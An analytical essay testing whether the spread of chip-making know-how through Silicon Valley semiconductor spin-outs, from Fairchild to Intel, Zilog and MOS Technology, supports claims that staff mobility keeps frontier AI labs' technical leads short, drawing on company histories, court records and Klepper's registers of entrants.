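# Silicon Valley's semiconductor spin-outs as a precedent for the spread of know-how between AI labs

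## The claim, and the background needed to test it

Silicon Valley's semiconductor spin-outs are the chip companies that engineers founded, from the late 1950s onward, after leaving other chip companies on the southern San Francisco Peninsula. A spin-out ("spinoff" in many papers) is a new company whose founders previously worked for another company in the same industry. Its parent is the company that its main founder left. The best-known parent is Fairchild Semiconductor, which eight former employees of another chip company started in 1957. California courts would not enforce contracts that forbade such moves. The episode has since become a precedent for the claim that when skilled people move freely between competing AI companies, no company keeps a technical lead for long and rivals end up pursuing similar strategies.

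Part of this claim comes from the chip industry. *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (Gilson, 1999) quotes Robert Noyce, a founder of both Fairchild and Intel, who in 1982 pointed to "the mobility of our personnel, which quickly diffuses knowledge of new techniques". The Computer History Museum describes spin-outs as an important way for technical knowledge and skills to spread, and the San Francisco Fed cites observers who credit the region's support for job changes with speeding up innovation. These statements describe the spread of knowledge, but don't include the further claims the precedent needs, that leads were short and that companies came to resemble one another.

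### The argument in five steps

1. Engineers changed employers often. Gilson reports that turnover at the region's electronics companies averaged more than 35 percent a year in the 1970s. That figure covers employees of every kind, whatever their reason for leaving. A narrower one comes from 1984, a year of severe recession in the chip industry, when 12 percent of a sample of Silicon Valley production engineers quit for a different employer.

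2. They carried know-how that rivals lacked. Know-how is practical knowledge of how to make something work, much of which people learn by doing and never write down.

3. California law let them. A non-compete is a contract term that bars an employee from working for, or founding, a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce such terms since the 1870s, and Gilson argues that this helps to explain the movement. The state does protect trade secrets, meaning confidential business information that nobody may improperly take or use.

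4. Leads were therefore short, and strategies similar.

5. Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, resemble the chip companies enough for the same to hold. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the core of this case: confidentiality agreements and trade secret law may hold back specific information, but they do not stop researchers from taking their expertise and methods to the next job. AI has its own spin-outs, too. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, took 20 people from OpenAI into a 60-person start-up before she announced it in February 2025, according to Reuters' sources, whom Fortune (2025) cites.

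Each step needs its own evidence. People can change jobs and bring little useful knowledge with them. Know-how can reach a rival that lacks the equipment or money to apply it. A lead can also be short for reasons unrelated to hiring, such as the leader selling a licence or the method appearing in a journal. The argument depends mostly on the "therefore" in the fourth step, and even high turnover figures cannot support that inference.

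### What the engineers were making

A semiconductor is a material that conducts electricity better than an insulator and worse than a metal. Silicon became the industry's dominant semiconductor. Traces of other elements change how it conducts. Phosphorus gives it extra electrons (n-type silicon), while boron leaves it short of them (p-type). The junction where the two types meet lets current through easily in only one direction. A transistor combines three such regions so that a small electrical signal controls a larger current, which allows it to amplify a signal or act as a switch. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first transistor in 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T.

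The most advanced silicon transistors of the late 1950s were called mesa transistors, after their raised, plateau-like shape. Their weakness was that the junctions were exposed at the edges. IEEE Spectrum's *The Silicon Dioxide Solution* reports that after Fairchild began selling them, some became unstable and one customer's stopped working altogether. A technician traced the failures to specks of dust and solder inside the sealed metal cans, and workers began tapping each can with a pencil eraser to see whether a loose particle would short the transistor.

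Jean Hoerni, one of Fairchild's founders, solved the problem with the planar process. Workers start with a wafer, a polished slice of silicon, covered with a thin layer of silicon dioxide. They coat it with a light-sensitive resin, shine light through a patterned plate called a mask, and use acid to open windows in the oxide. In a furnace, impurity atoms enter the silicon only through these windows. The atoms spread sideways as well as downward, so the junction reaches the surface under the oxide, slightly beyond the edge of the window. Until then, the standard practice was to strip off the oxide afterwards because engineers at Bell Labs and elsewhere considered it dirty. Hoerni left it on, and it sealed the junctions against dust and moisture.

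The same oxide layer made the integrated circuit practical. An integrated circuit is a complete electronic circuit. In the monolithic kind, which became the industry's main product, all the parts sit in a single piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had built a working prototype in 1958 but joined its parts with separate wires. Noyce realised that, because the oxide was an excellent insulator, Fairchild could connect the transistors during manufacturing by laying aluminium strips on top of it. A Fairchild team under Jay Last built the first planar integrated circuit in 1960.

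### Why documents were not enough

The planar process is easy to describe, and Hoerni's first description, in December 1957, took up only two pages of his notebook. Fairchild didn't sell its first planar transistor until April 1960, partly because the young company was busy bringing its first mesa transistors to market. But when its engineers did turn to the new method, IEEE Spectrum recounts, only a few transistors in every hundred worked, far fewer than with the mesa process. They had to find and fix one fault after another, such as pinholes in the oxide, before they could make the device in quantity.

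Yield is the share of devices that work, and small differences at each step can change it a lot. Suppose a process has twenty steps and each independently leaves 95 percent of the devices good. About 36 percent will survive all twenty (0.95^20). If each step leaves 99 percent good, about 82 percent will survive. A rival that knows every step on paper but achieves 95 percent at each instead of 99 therefore gets less than half as many working devices from the same number of wafers.

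Small differences of this kind came from furnace temperatures and timings, the cleanliness of the room and chemicals, and the alignment of the masks. Even a capable team could fail at the furnace work alone. Michael Riordan describes an example in The Electrochemical Society Interface (2007). William Shockley, the Nobel laureate who had previously employed Fairchild's founders, wanted his staff to make a switching device. They had to polish the two faces of a wafer exactly parallel and then drive impurities in from both sides at once. If they weren't precise enough, the impurities reached irregular depths and the devices behaved differently from one another.

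Holbrook, Cohen and colleagues (2000), in *The Nature, Sources, and Consequences of Firm Differences in the Early History*, studied four early chip companies through archives and interviews. They found that Fairchild's researchers relied on educated guesses and didn't investigate further once a likely fix solved the problem. Much of what the company knew was therefore specific to its own production lines, and even its own staff could not fully explain it scientifically.

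Some know-how also spread through documents. In 1951 and 1952 Bell Labs taught transistor technology at symposia, and it licensed its patents to any company that would pay a $25,000 advance on royalties. In December 1956 AT&T's manufacturing arm sent Shockley an unpublished paper by Carl Frosch and Lincoln Derick of Bell Labs on using silicon dioxide as a mask. Shockley had access to the paper through a patent licence, and Riordan shows that he passed it round his technical staff about nine months before it was published. The technique became one of the foundations of the integrated circuit.

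Gilson's distinction between information and tacit knowledge helps sort these cases. Information is the formal idea of an innovation, and it travels easily anywhere, as a journal article does. Tacit knowledge is the skill and experience people need to develop the idea and put it to work. It passes between people who are close to one another, and it becomes available to a new employer when an employee changes jobs. Know-how, as defined above, is largely tacit knowledge. The Frosch and Derick paper was information, while knowing how to get a good yield from the process it described was tacit knowledge.

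The precedent needs two qualifications. First, Gilson draws on research about industry life cycles, according to which tacit knowledge matters most while a technology is young and less once products and methods become standard. If so, job changes should spread an advantage most effectively in an industry's early years. Second, know-how may be scattered over many people. Holbrook and colleagues found that until about 1960, two established electronics manufacturers, Sprague Electric and Motorola, kept up with semiconductor technology partly by hiring individuals and whole teams from Bell Labs, RCA and General Electric. The integrated circuit was harder for both because it required several connected techniques at once, and a company that had mastered only some of them struggled. They were also recruiting from companies that no longer led the field. This history supports the idea that hiring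 transfers know-how, but it also suggests that a few hires from the wrong place may transfer too little.

### What counts as a short lead or a similar strategy

A lead is the time from when one company first develops a product or capability until a rival matches it. Its length depends on what the rival has to match.

A company's lead may be in a single product. At a trade show in August 1958, Fairchild's founders discovered that nobody else was selling silicon mesa transistors. About two years later, Texas Instruments, Motorola and Rheem Semiconductor were selling them at competitive prices. Rheem was a Fairchild spin-out, but the other two were established companies, so even this simple case does not show that departing employees ended Fairchild's lead.

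A lead in process technology is broader, because a better way of manufacturing improves everything a company makes. Fairchild's planar process gave it such a lead. The company eventually licensed the process to other manufacturers, including Bell Labs, and the rest of the industry adopted it or left the business. In this case, diffusion (the spread of a technique from the company that first had it to others) happened at least partly through contracts that Fairchild signed.

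A change in sales rankings is poor evidence about who had the best technology. In the 1960s Fairchild's laboratory still produced leading research while its factories and new products fell behind those of competitors, and the company lost market share. The claim that no company keeps a technical lead therefore needs evidence about products and processes.

"Similar strategy" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Companies may take the same technical approach, building things in the same way, or they may have the same business plan, offering similar products to similar customers. Former Fairchild employees founded both Intel (1968) and AMD (1969), and both companies made silicon integrated circuits, but their business plans were very different. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchildren*, AMD planned to sell improved versions of popular circuits from Fairchild and Texas Instruments,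 whereas Intel set out to replace the magnetic memory in computers with memory chips, which did not yet have an established market.

Where companies' technical approaches did converge, hiring is only one possible cause. A good enough product on the open market can lead competitors to adopt the same method even if nobody changes jobs. In the late 1950s the US armed services wanted smaller circuits, and companies tried different ways of making them. Motorola and Sprague mounted separate transistors on a ceramic base with printed wiring, while Fairchild put the whole circuit into one piece of silicon, known as a monolithic circuit. According to Holbrook and colleagues, each company followed its own past experience rather than trying to match a rival. Motorola and Sprague switched to the monolithic circuit once its advantages had become apparent.

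### What each kind of evidence can show

Company histories are the best evidence of how spin-outs spread know-how, because they can show who left, what those people knew, and what the new company could do as a result. They cannot establish how common the pattern was, and historians tend to choose companies that left good records. Holbrook and colleagues warn that their four cases do not fully represent the industry.

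Registers that list entrants to the industry and where their founders had worked can show how many entrants were spin-outs, which parents they came from, and how they fared. The results depend on what the compiler counts. "Fairchildren" are companies founded by former Fairchild employees, and often the descendants of those companies as well. A 1986 family tree of the industry traced 126 semiconductor companies directly to Fairchild, according to the Computer History Museum. An analyst's 2014 count came to more than 92 publicly traded Bay Area technology companies of all kinds. A company can also qualify without receiving any chip-making know-how. The museum's own list includes the database company Oracle because Oracle received investment from a venture capital firm founded by a Fairchild alumnus and later bought another company.

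Histories and registers can't show what would have happened if the engineers had stayed put. Comparisons between regions come closer to showing this. The usual comparison is between Silicon Valley and Route 128, the electronics and computer district around Boston, because Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not. Gilson treats the pair as a natural experiment, but the regions differ in many ways besides their law, and the industry had other reasons to move fast. Davis (2001), in *Learning the Silicon Valley Way*, reviews the career of Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Fairchild and Intel, and gives central importance to the size of the technological opportunity. When a field has so much left to discover, newcomers may catch up with a leader without hiring any of its people.

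Changes in the law within a state allow a sharper test, because researchers can compare the same place before and after. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) uses such changes across US states. Where non-competes became easier to enforce, companies invested more in research and development, but inventors changed jobs less, fewer new businesses formed, and the number of patents fell. The paper also presents evidence that knowledge spread less. This is the strongest kind of support for a causal link between job changes and the spread of knowledge, though patent counts do not measure how long a company stays ahead of its rivals.

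## Company histories: what departing engineers took with them

### Shockley to Fairchild, 1957

The eight men who signed papers to found Fairchild Semiconductor on 19 September 1957 had no product and $1.38 million from an East Coast camera and instrument maker, according to *Fairchild Semiconductor* (Laws, 2017). They knew the furnace work that turns silicon into transistors, having learned it from William Shockley, who had brought the methods from Bell Labs. *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968* (Berlin, 2001) cites another historian's finding that the group had already built experimental mesa transistors in Shockley's laboratory. Fairchild introduced its first transistor in August 1958, eleven months after the founding. The Computer History Museum's *1958* entry traces the design to Bell Labs techniques that the eight had encountered while working for Shockley.

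The departing engineers soon turned their know-how into a product, but Shockley did not lose a lead, because he had no transistor on the market. He had set his laboratory to work on the four-layer diode, a difficult switching device of his own. Harry Sello, who followed Noyce to Fairchild six months later, told Berlin that Shockley's people could have made the silicon transistor "as easy as falling off a log" if Shockley had let them. The eight also knew that Shockley had tried to gain an advantage with a new way of growing silicon crystals and failed. Fairchild learned from that failure and developed a cheap method that worked.

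Shockley's company never recovered. Its backer sold it, the buyer resold it to ITT, and ITT closed it in 1968. A few months after the eight left, another Shockley employee, Dean Knapic, founded Knapic Electro-Physics. Berlin mentions its poor record as a reminder that a company's origins don't determine how well it does.

### Fairchild to Rheem, 1959

Fairchild's own people began leaving within two years. The liveliest source for these departures is Hoefler (2012), an archive copy of three articles that the trade journalist Don Hoefler wrote in 1971. He often didn't name the insiders he talked to, and some of his details conflict with other accounts.

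Fairchild's owners had recruited Ed Baldwin from Hughes to be general manager. In the spring of 1959 he left to form Rheem Semiconductor, with money from Rheem Manufacturing. Hoefler puts the departure in March and says ten key people went with him. Berlin, relying on a 1960 newspaper report, counts eight senior operations people, five of them engineers, and says the founders chose Noyce to succeed Baldwin in May.

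Fairchild sued, claiming among other things that Baldwin's group had stolen its "cook book", or manufacturing manual, and that the manual had later come back by post in a plain envelope. A leading member of the Rheem group confirmed the theft to Hoefler and said the group was saved by the doctrine of clean hands, under which a court may refuse to help a party that has itself acted unfairly. The defendants had told the court how Fairchild's founders treated Shockley. The two sides settled privately. According to Hoefler, Rheem paid $70,000 and agreed not to use one of Fairchild's process steps.

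Rheem had both the written recipe and people who had run the process, so nobody can say how much either would have helped alone. Together they were enough for Rheem to match Fairchild's mesa transistors by about 1960. But by then Fairchild was moving to planar devices. Laws, drawing on the company's own accounts, reports that these had made Fairchild the largest American producer of high-performance silicon transistors by the end of 1961. Rheem's owners sold it to Raytheon that year. Hoefler thinks the lawsuit had crippled it.

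### Amelco, Signetics and General Microelectronics, 1961–1963

In 1961 half of Fairchild's founders left: Jean Hoerni, Jay Last, Eugene Kleiner and Sheldon Roberts. They included the men behind the planar process and the first planar integrated circuit. The four founded Amelco to make integrated circuits for Teledyne's military and aerospace business. Hoefler judged ten years later that Amelco had never been a major challenger to Fairchild. One likely reason is that Amelco existed to serve Teledyne, not to win Fairchild's customers, which suggests that know-how alone is not enough to end a company's lead.

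Signetics, which another group from Fairchild founded in the same year, sold its circuits on the open market. The Computer History Museum calls it the first stand-alone integrated-circuit company. Its first backers grew impatient with its early losses, and Corning Glass Works took control. By about 1970 Signetics was competing for fourth place in the market.

In explaining why so many people left, Hoefler emphasises grievances about the New York headquarters, which was stingy with stock options and spent California's profits on unwise acquisitions. Berlin adds that spin-outs came mainly in two waves, 1961–63 and 1968–69, each formed around a promising technology. The first wave formed around the planar process and the integrated circuit, and the second around large-scale integration, which put far more transistors on each chip. Engineers thus left when there was a lot of new technology to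 develop, which by itself makes a leader easier to catch.

General Microelectronics, founded in 1963, was the first company set up to make metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) circuits. In an MOS transistor, the voltage on an electrode called the gate acts through a thin layer of oxide to control the current in the silicon below. Three of the four founders came from Fairchild, as did Frank Wanlass, who had given Fairchild its early start in MOS. In 1964 the new company introduced the first commercial MOS integrated circuit. Fairchild had trouble with the same technology. It once announced that an MOS transistor would soon be on sale, then said three weeks later that the device was still in the laboratory. In a 1967 conversation, Noyce admitted that Fairchild's record in MOS had been erratic, and Hoefler's report of the conversation linked this to Wanlass's departure.

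This departure seems to have both helped a rival and weakened the parent. The rival still didn't prosper, and the know-how had to move to a third company before it supported a sound business. Philco-Ford bought General Microelectronics in 1966, lost more than $1 million a month on it, and moved what remained to Pennsylvania. Howard Bobb, one of the founders, had meanwhile left to start American Micro-Systems (AMI), which made MOS profitable and by 1971 had close to half the market, according to Hoefler.

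Fairchild had sued General Microelectronics as well. A former insider told Hoefler that no money changed hands in the settlement. To let Fairchild save face, the defendants found a process they had no interest in and promised not to use it.

### Sporck to National, 1967

Charles Sporck was Fairchild's general manager, and the people who left with him or soon afterwards had run its integrated-circuit production, overseas operations and marketing. They knew how to make chips cheaply in large numbers and how to sell them. Investors had bought two failing companies, National Semiconductor in Connecticut and a Fairchild spin-out called Molectro in Santa Clara, and put Sporck in charge of the combined company. Within three years National had risen from near the bottom of the industry to compete with Signetics for fourth place.

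Hoefler considered this potentially the most damaging spin-out up to then, but Fairchild did not sue. He suggests this was because Sporck was on good terms with Fairchild's top management and because several Fairchild insiders had bought National's shares cheaply before the move became public.

Bernard Rothlein led a group out of Sperry in Connecticut to found National Semiconductor in 1959, and Sperry sued. Its lawyer showed the court a large organisation chart and covered each departed employee's box with a black square. According to the journalist Hoefler, this worked, and the case severely weakened National. He thought a California court would have laughed at it, but that was a guess about a single lawsuit.

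The trade press was already reporting a fall in Fairchild's profits from integrated circuits in November 1966, some months before Sporck left, which suggests that his exit did not start the company's decline. Laws attributes Fairchild's losses the following autumn to an industry downturn and to market share lost to Texas Instruments, an established company.

### Silicon gates: Fairchild to Intel, Intel to Zilog

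Noyce and Moore left Fairchild in the summer of 1968 to found Intel. They planned to make memory chips with silicon-gate MOS, a process that Fairchild had developed but had not yet used commercially on any significant scale.

Earlier MOS transistors had aluminium gates. Aluminium cannot withstand the furnace that forms the two doped regions on either side of the gate, so workers had to make those regions first and then lay the gate over the gap between them. They could not align it perfectly, so they let it overlap both regions, which made the transistor bigger and slower. Silicon withstands the heat, so workers can put a silicon gate down first and use it as a mask. The doped regions then form at its edges with almost no overlap. Engineers at Bell Labs had already made transistors this way when Federico Faggin and Tom Klein, at Fairchild, built what Laws describes as the first commercial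 silicon-gate devices.

Fairchild had also thought about memory chips. Robert Norman filed an early patent on one, and although Moore at first dismissed the idea as "economically ridiculous", he had changed his mind by 1963. But the company struggled to move new processes from its laboratory in Palo Alto to its factory in Mountain View, a few miles away. Berlin's archival notes give examples from 1961. A wrong furnace temperature wasted almost two weeks' work on one transistor, and researchers reported that trimming the oxide now helped, though a year earlier it had not. Later in the decade the two sites were at odds over MOS. If Fairchild had this much trouble moving know-how between its own buildings, a rival was unlikely to pick it up from documents or casual conversation.

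Intel could avoid this problem because its founders recruited both scientists and managers from Fairchild and developed new processes on the production line, without a separate research laboratory. It had a silicon-gate memory chip on the market in 1969. Faggin, the man most closely associated with silicon-gate know-how, was still at Fairchild then and joined Intel in 1970. Other Fairchild people therefore brought the know-how to Intel, including Andrew Grove, who had worked on making MOS reliable.

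Fairchild kept losing MOS staff. In November 1970 the trade magazine Electronics (1970) reported that the company had let go Jack Gates, who was reputed to have made its MOS work, and that the manager due to replace him had gone to Intersil Memories. Fairchild never built a position in MOS memory comparable to Intel's, but it did well in high-speed memory for supercomputers, and the Cray-1 contained 65,000 of its chips.

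Intel is the strongest case for the precedent. Fairchild made the first commercial silicon-gate device, and Intel matched it in about a year with a plan, a process and people that all came from Fairchild. The two companies then adopted different strategies, specialising in different kinds of memory.

Faggin, who had led the design of Intel's first microprocessor, a chip that holds a computer's central processing unit, left in 1974 to found Zilog with another Intel employee, Ralph Ungermann. Masatoshi Shima, who had worked on Intel's 8080 microprocessor, followed them. Zilog's Z80 came out in 1976, two years after the 8080, and could run programs written for the 8080. In this case the products did converge, and the designers' experience at Intel surely helped. But Zilog also had a commercial reason to stay close to Intel's design, because customers could keep the software they already had.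 Intel also already had a competitor before Faggin left, since Motorola had announced its own microprocessor, the 6800, in the same year as the 8080.

### Hogan and Motorola v. Fairchild

In August 1968, after Noyce left, Fairchild hired a new chief executive, Lester Hogan, who had run Motorola's semiconductor division in Phoenix, Arizona. Seven other Motorola executives also joined Fairchild. Motorola sued before the end of the month. TIME's *Management* reported at the time that Motorola wanted damages and an order to stop Fairchild from hiring more of its people.

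The judgment in *Motorola, Inc. v. Fairchild Camera and Instrument Corp* (Copple, 1973) is valuable evidence because it deals directly with what the executives knew and whether Fairchild used it. Motorola took eight weeks to present its side, with some 75 witnesses and about 560 exhibits. After Motorola finished, Copple, the federal judge, ruled that the evidence already weighed against the company, and he dismissed the case on 13 March 1973.

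He described Motorola as a low-cost mass producer and Fairchild as better known for research and development. Fairchild therefore stood to gain manufacturing skill. The eight men were well placed to supply it, because their jobs had included running integrated-circuit operations, production control, quality control and plant equipment.

Motorola first argued that the men had no right to leave, because each had agreed to stay for a year when he accepted share options in March 1968. Copple read this as a condition of the options, so that anyone who left early lost them. He also found that no contract limited where the men could work afterwards, and he cited decisions from many states for the rule that a competitor may hire people who are free to leave. Because Motorola had no non-competes to enforce, the case did not test California's refusal to enforce them.

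Copple applied California law to the remaining claims, which concerned trade secrets. Motorola first listed 140 secrets, covering virtually every step in making a semiconductor. It dropped 134 of them before trial and added four others, leaving ten, all of which concerned two transistor packages, one plastic and one aluminium. Nobody claimed that the executives had taken documents. They had signed confidentiality agreements, but Motorola had never told them which of its methods it regarded as secret, and Copple concluded that the company itself did not know.

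He also found that Motorola had made little effort to keep the methods secret. From 1965 it had given tours of the production line for the plastic-packaged transistors, which accounted for five of the ten claimed secrets. The visitors included customers who made the same product, competitors' employees whom Motorola hoped to recruit, and a man from the equipment maker that later built Fairchild's line. They could time the machines, question the operators and run one of the supposedly secret machines while watching it through a microscope. A trade magazine published photographs of the line. Motorola's own patents described many of the steps, and in 1967 the European company Ferranti had described an almost identical line in its sales literature. Motorola's expert witness conceded much of this under cross-examination.

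These findings matter more to the precedent than the verdict does, because they show that competitors were learning about Motorola's production methods before the eight men resigned. Chip companies also routinely bought and examined one another's products and read one another's patents. Copple found no evidence that any particular defendant had disclosed any particular information, although anyone who saw only the hiring in 1968 and the similar Fairchild production line that followed would have had good reason to connect them. The closest thing to such evidence was that William Lehner, who had overseen production equipment at Motorola, ordered equipment for Fairchild. The evidence indicated that he had specified only what the equipment should achieve, and Fairchild's line handled the parts differently.

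Motorola also failed to show that it had suffered. Understudies replaced all eight men, and the division had record sales and profits in 1969. Its unit costs kept falling and its market share kept rising up to the trial in mid-1972. By then, Motorola's shares had almost doubled from their price on 1 August 1968, adjusted for a split, while Fairchild's had fallen about 20 percent. Copple wrote that if the evidence proved anything, it was that Motorola had profited from the departures and Fairchild had not.

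Useful know-how may still have gone to Fairchild. Copple had to decide whether Motorola had proved trade secrets and damage, and an executive's general skill in running a factory is not a trade secret. Berlin counts about sixty former Motorola employees who went to Fairchild within two years, and the court treated the lower-level moves as normal for the industry. Share prices do not isolate Hogan's contribution either, because Fairchild was in difficulty before he arrived. In July 1970, International Management ran an article called "How Hogan Rescued Fairchild". Laws is less positive, writing that revenue grew substantially under the new team but the company never regained its former profitability.

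Fairchild gained experienced people by hiring from a competitor, but Hogan's arrival also drove out some of its own. Hoefler writes that it was traumatic for many Fairchild veterans and that the pace of spin-outs increased at once. Hogan moved Jerry Sanders from his marketing job to a vice-presidency with vague duties, and Sanders soon joined the group that founded AMD.

### Motorola to MOS Technology, 1974

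A second group left Motorola's chip business in 1974, and this time a competing product clearly followed. Chuck Peddle and several other engineers who had worked on the 6800 microprocessor joined MOS Technology, a small Pennsylvania company that made calculator chips. Peddle had found many potential customers who liked the 6800 but could not afford it. By his account, Motorola had told him to stop pursuing a cheaper version. In September 1975 MOS Technology began selling the 6502, a similar but simpler processor, for $25. Within weeks Motorola cut the price of a single 6800 from $175 to $69.

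Motorola sued again, and in the 1976 settlement MOS Technology paid $200,000 and withdrew the 6501, a sister chip to the 6502 that fitted the same socket as Motorola's 6800. The 6502 stayed on sale and became the processor of the Apple II.

The engineers took with them design experience and, perhaps more important, an understanding of what customers would pay. MOS Technology supplied the factory and production skill. Like Shockley's eight, the engineers built something their old employer had chosen not to make. Their move is also relevant to the legal part of the argument because they went from Arizona to Pennsylvania, so California's law played no part. Engineers could leave as a group and compete outside California too, at least where the employer had not bound them with a non-compete or could not enforce one.

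### What the family tree leaves out

Writers usually show the scale of the spin-outs with the 1986 family tree that SEMI, a trade association, based on Hoefler's research, but they disagree on what it contains. The Computer History Museum counts 126 direct descendants of Fairchild, and Laws counts 125. Kenney and Patton (2006), in *The Coevolution of Technologies and Institutions*, count 134 spin-offs, but their total combines those from Fairchild and its successor companies.

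A more serious problem is that the chart's lines show where founders had worked, not what they brought with them. Amelco had the inventor of the planar process and National had a team of production and marketing managers, but both appear simply as Fairchild spin-outs. The chart also continues long after Fairchild's methods were new. Kenney and Patton find 46 Silicon Valley entrants on it from 1981 to 1986 alone. Some start-ups of those years had little use for furnace skills because they designed chips and paid other companies to make them.

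Of the three chip companies around San Diego that Hoefler counted as Fairchild descendants in 1971, two appear to have gained know-how at least partly through arrangements between companies. One belonged to Burroughs, an established computer maker, and was being set up with know-how from AMI. The other, Garrett Micro-Circuits, was AMI's second source, meaning an additional supplier of the same chips, and AMI was heavily involved in it.

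Market value is an even weaker measure. The 92 public companies in the analyst's 2014 count were worth about $2.1 trillion, whereas Fairchild was never worth more than $2.5 billion. But a company can be linked to Fairchild through an investment alone, as Oracle is, and the total doesn't show what would have happened without Fairchild. Kenney and Patton call the question of whether Fairchild was irreplaceable "probably unanswerable", since other electronics companies were already gathering in the area in the 1950s.

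Company histories also have gaps that more archival work may never fill. They favour well-documented companies, but the museum says that many more of the region's start-ups failed than succeeded. Knapic Electro-Physics appears only in a footnote in Berlin's article. A systematic count of founders and their previous employers, like the economist Steven Klepper's, includes the failures. But no count can identify the engineers who joined a competitor and kept their old employer's methods secret, because keeping a secret leads to no lawsuit or matching product. Even the disputes that reached court are partly hidden. Fairchild settled with both Rheem and General Microelectronics on secret terms, which became public only because people talked to Hoefler, and Copple sealed his detailed findings on the Motorola case.

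## Registers of chip companies: inherited strategies and departures from them

Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, started from a trade directory in order to include chip companies that left few records. The directory, the Electronics Buyer's Guide, listed manufacturers by product every year. It began listing makers of integrated circuits in 1965, a few years after the first circuits went on sale, and stopped publication after 1987. Klepper found 623 American companies that entered the business in that period. He took their locations, years of entry and exit, and types of circuit from the listings.

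Tracing the founders' backgrounds was harder because no single source covered them. Earlier editions of the directory showed which entrants had already been making transistors or other electronic products. For new companies in Silicon Valley, Klepper used the SEMI family tree. He also had yearly sales lists, starting in 1974, from the consulting firm Integrated Circuit Engineering (ICE). These covered merchant producers (companies that sell chips to others instead of making them only for their own equipment) whose sales reached a threshold. Klepper could trace the backgrounds of 92 of the 101 listed producers that had entered by 1986.

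The SEMI tree includes small spin-outs in Silicon Valley, but equally small ones in Boston or Dallas are missing unless their sales grew enough for ICE to list them. ICE's directory also never listed two prominent producers, Micron and VLSI Technology. Klepper therefore had 623 companies for studying location and technique, but only about a hundred of the larger ones for most questions about ancestry.

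### Parents and their spin-outs

Klepper identified 91 spin-outs and assigned each to a single parent, the main founder's last employer. This is partly why he attributes only 24 to Fairchild, while the Computer History Museum counts 126. Intersil, for example, doesn't count as a Fairchild spin-out even though one of Fairchild's founders started it, because he had started other chip companies in between.

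Three companies that came from Fairchild produced spin-outs of their own. National had nine, Intel six and Signetics five. Among the ICE-listed companies that Klepper could trace, 53 of the 56 in Silicon Valley were spin-outs, compared with 15 of the 36 elsewhere.

The raw totals exaggerate the difference between regions, because Klepper could find small spin-outs only in Silicon Valley. For a fairer comparison, he counted only spin-outs that grew large enough to reach the ICE lists. For each year in the lives of 96 companies, he estimated the chance that the company would produce at least one such spin-out. After controlling for market share, age, any recent takeover and the calendar year, he estimated that a Silicon Valley company was about 5.2 times as likely as one elsewhere to produce such a spin-out in a given year.

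Fairchild accounts for much of that gap. When Klepper excluded Fairchild, the ratio fell to about 2.3 and was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard that chance alone would meet one time in ten.

Klepper's earlier paper, *Silicon Valley* (2007), gives simpler figures. Companies in the region produced 0.068 ICE-listed spin-outs per year of operation, or roughly one every 15 years, compared with 0.017, or one every 59 years, for companies elsewhere. Without Fairchild, the Silicon Valley figure drops to 0.048, or one every 21 years. When Klepper excluded Fairchild and compared only companies that had ranked among the top 20 in sales, Silicon Valley's rate was still nearly twice that of other places, but he could no longer rule out chance.

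Spin-outs were therefore probably more common in Silicon Valley even apart from Fairchild, though the size of the difference is uncertain. Klepper doesn't establish why, but he mentions California's treatment of non-competes, the example that successful founders set for their colleagues, and easier access to money for start-ups.

### A model of inheritance

Klepper also wanted to explain why some parent companies had so many successful spin-outs. His model has two types of company, high-competence (H) and low-competence (L), with typical profits Π<sub>H</sub> and Π<sub>L</sub>, where Π<sub>H</sub> is larger. Each would-be entrant's expected profit is the typical profit for its type plus luck, which is equally likely to take any value between −½ and ½. It enters only if the total is at least zero, so its probability of entering is Π + ½, where Π is the typical profit for its type.

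A spin-out can have high competence only if its parent does, and even then only with probability p<sub>s</sub>. A potential founder at a high-competence company therefore goes ahead with probability

p<sub>s</sub>(Π<sub>H</sub> + ½) + (1 − p<sub>s</sub>)(Π<sub>L</sub> + ½),

while one at a low-competence company goes ahead with probability Π<sub>L</sub> + ½. Suppose Π<sub>H</sub> is 0.3, Π<sub>L</sub> is −0.3 and p<sub>s</sub> is one half. The first probability is then 50 percent and the second 20 percent. Better companies have more spin-outs in this model even though every company has the same number of potential founders. Their spin-outs also tend to be larger and to survive longer.

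Klepper also assumes that spin-outs resemble their parents. A spin-out is more likely than a randomly chosen company in the industry to have a trait if its parent has it, and less likely if its parent lacks it. Because he assumes this inheritance rather than deriving it from the rest of the model, it needs separate evidence.

In Klepper's model, location only determines where founders set up, which is close to home. An older view, dating back to the economist Alfred Marshall, is that companies benefit from being near one another because they can share workers, suppliers and ideas. Boschma (2015), in *Do spinoff dynamics or agglomeration externalities drive industry clustering?*, describes Klepper's theory as a challenge to that view. The disagreement matters to the precedent because companies throughout a region should catch up with its leader if know-how leaks to neighbours, whereas the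 benefit goes to those whose founders worked for the leader if know-how passes from companies to their spin-outs.

### Ancestry and survival

To test the model, Klepper looked at how long companies stayed in the integrated-circuit business. He compared other entrants with 29 spin-outs whose parents had ranked in the top 20 by sales in the year the spin-out was founded or the five years before. The spin-outs' risk of leaving the business in any given year was 84 percent lower, after he controlled for region, earlier products, period of entry and starting technique.

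If an ordinary entrant has a 10 percent chance of leaving each year, it has about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years. An 84 percent lower risk reduces the yearly chance of leaving to 1.6 percent and raises the chance of lasting ten years to 85 percent.

The true advantage was probably smaller. Klepper knew the parent companies mainly for firms on the ICE lists, which included only firms above a certain size. Larger firms usually last longer whatever their ancestry, so some of the 84 percent may reflect how firms were selected for the data. Klepper acknowledges this but argues that any such bias should affect all regions about equally and so should not distort comparisons between them.

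His regional comparison suggests that descent mattered more than location. Before he took account of parents, Silicon Valley companies had a yearly risk of exit about 30 percent lower than companies outside the main electronics regions. Once he added ancestry, the difference almost vanished. When he measured success by whether a company ever reached the top 20, having a leading parent greatly raised the odds, and the remaining Silicon Valley advantage was no longer statistically significant. But only seven of the 29 spin-outs with leading parents were outside Silicon Valley, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a good parent from the effect of a good location.

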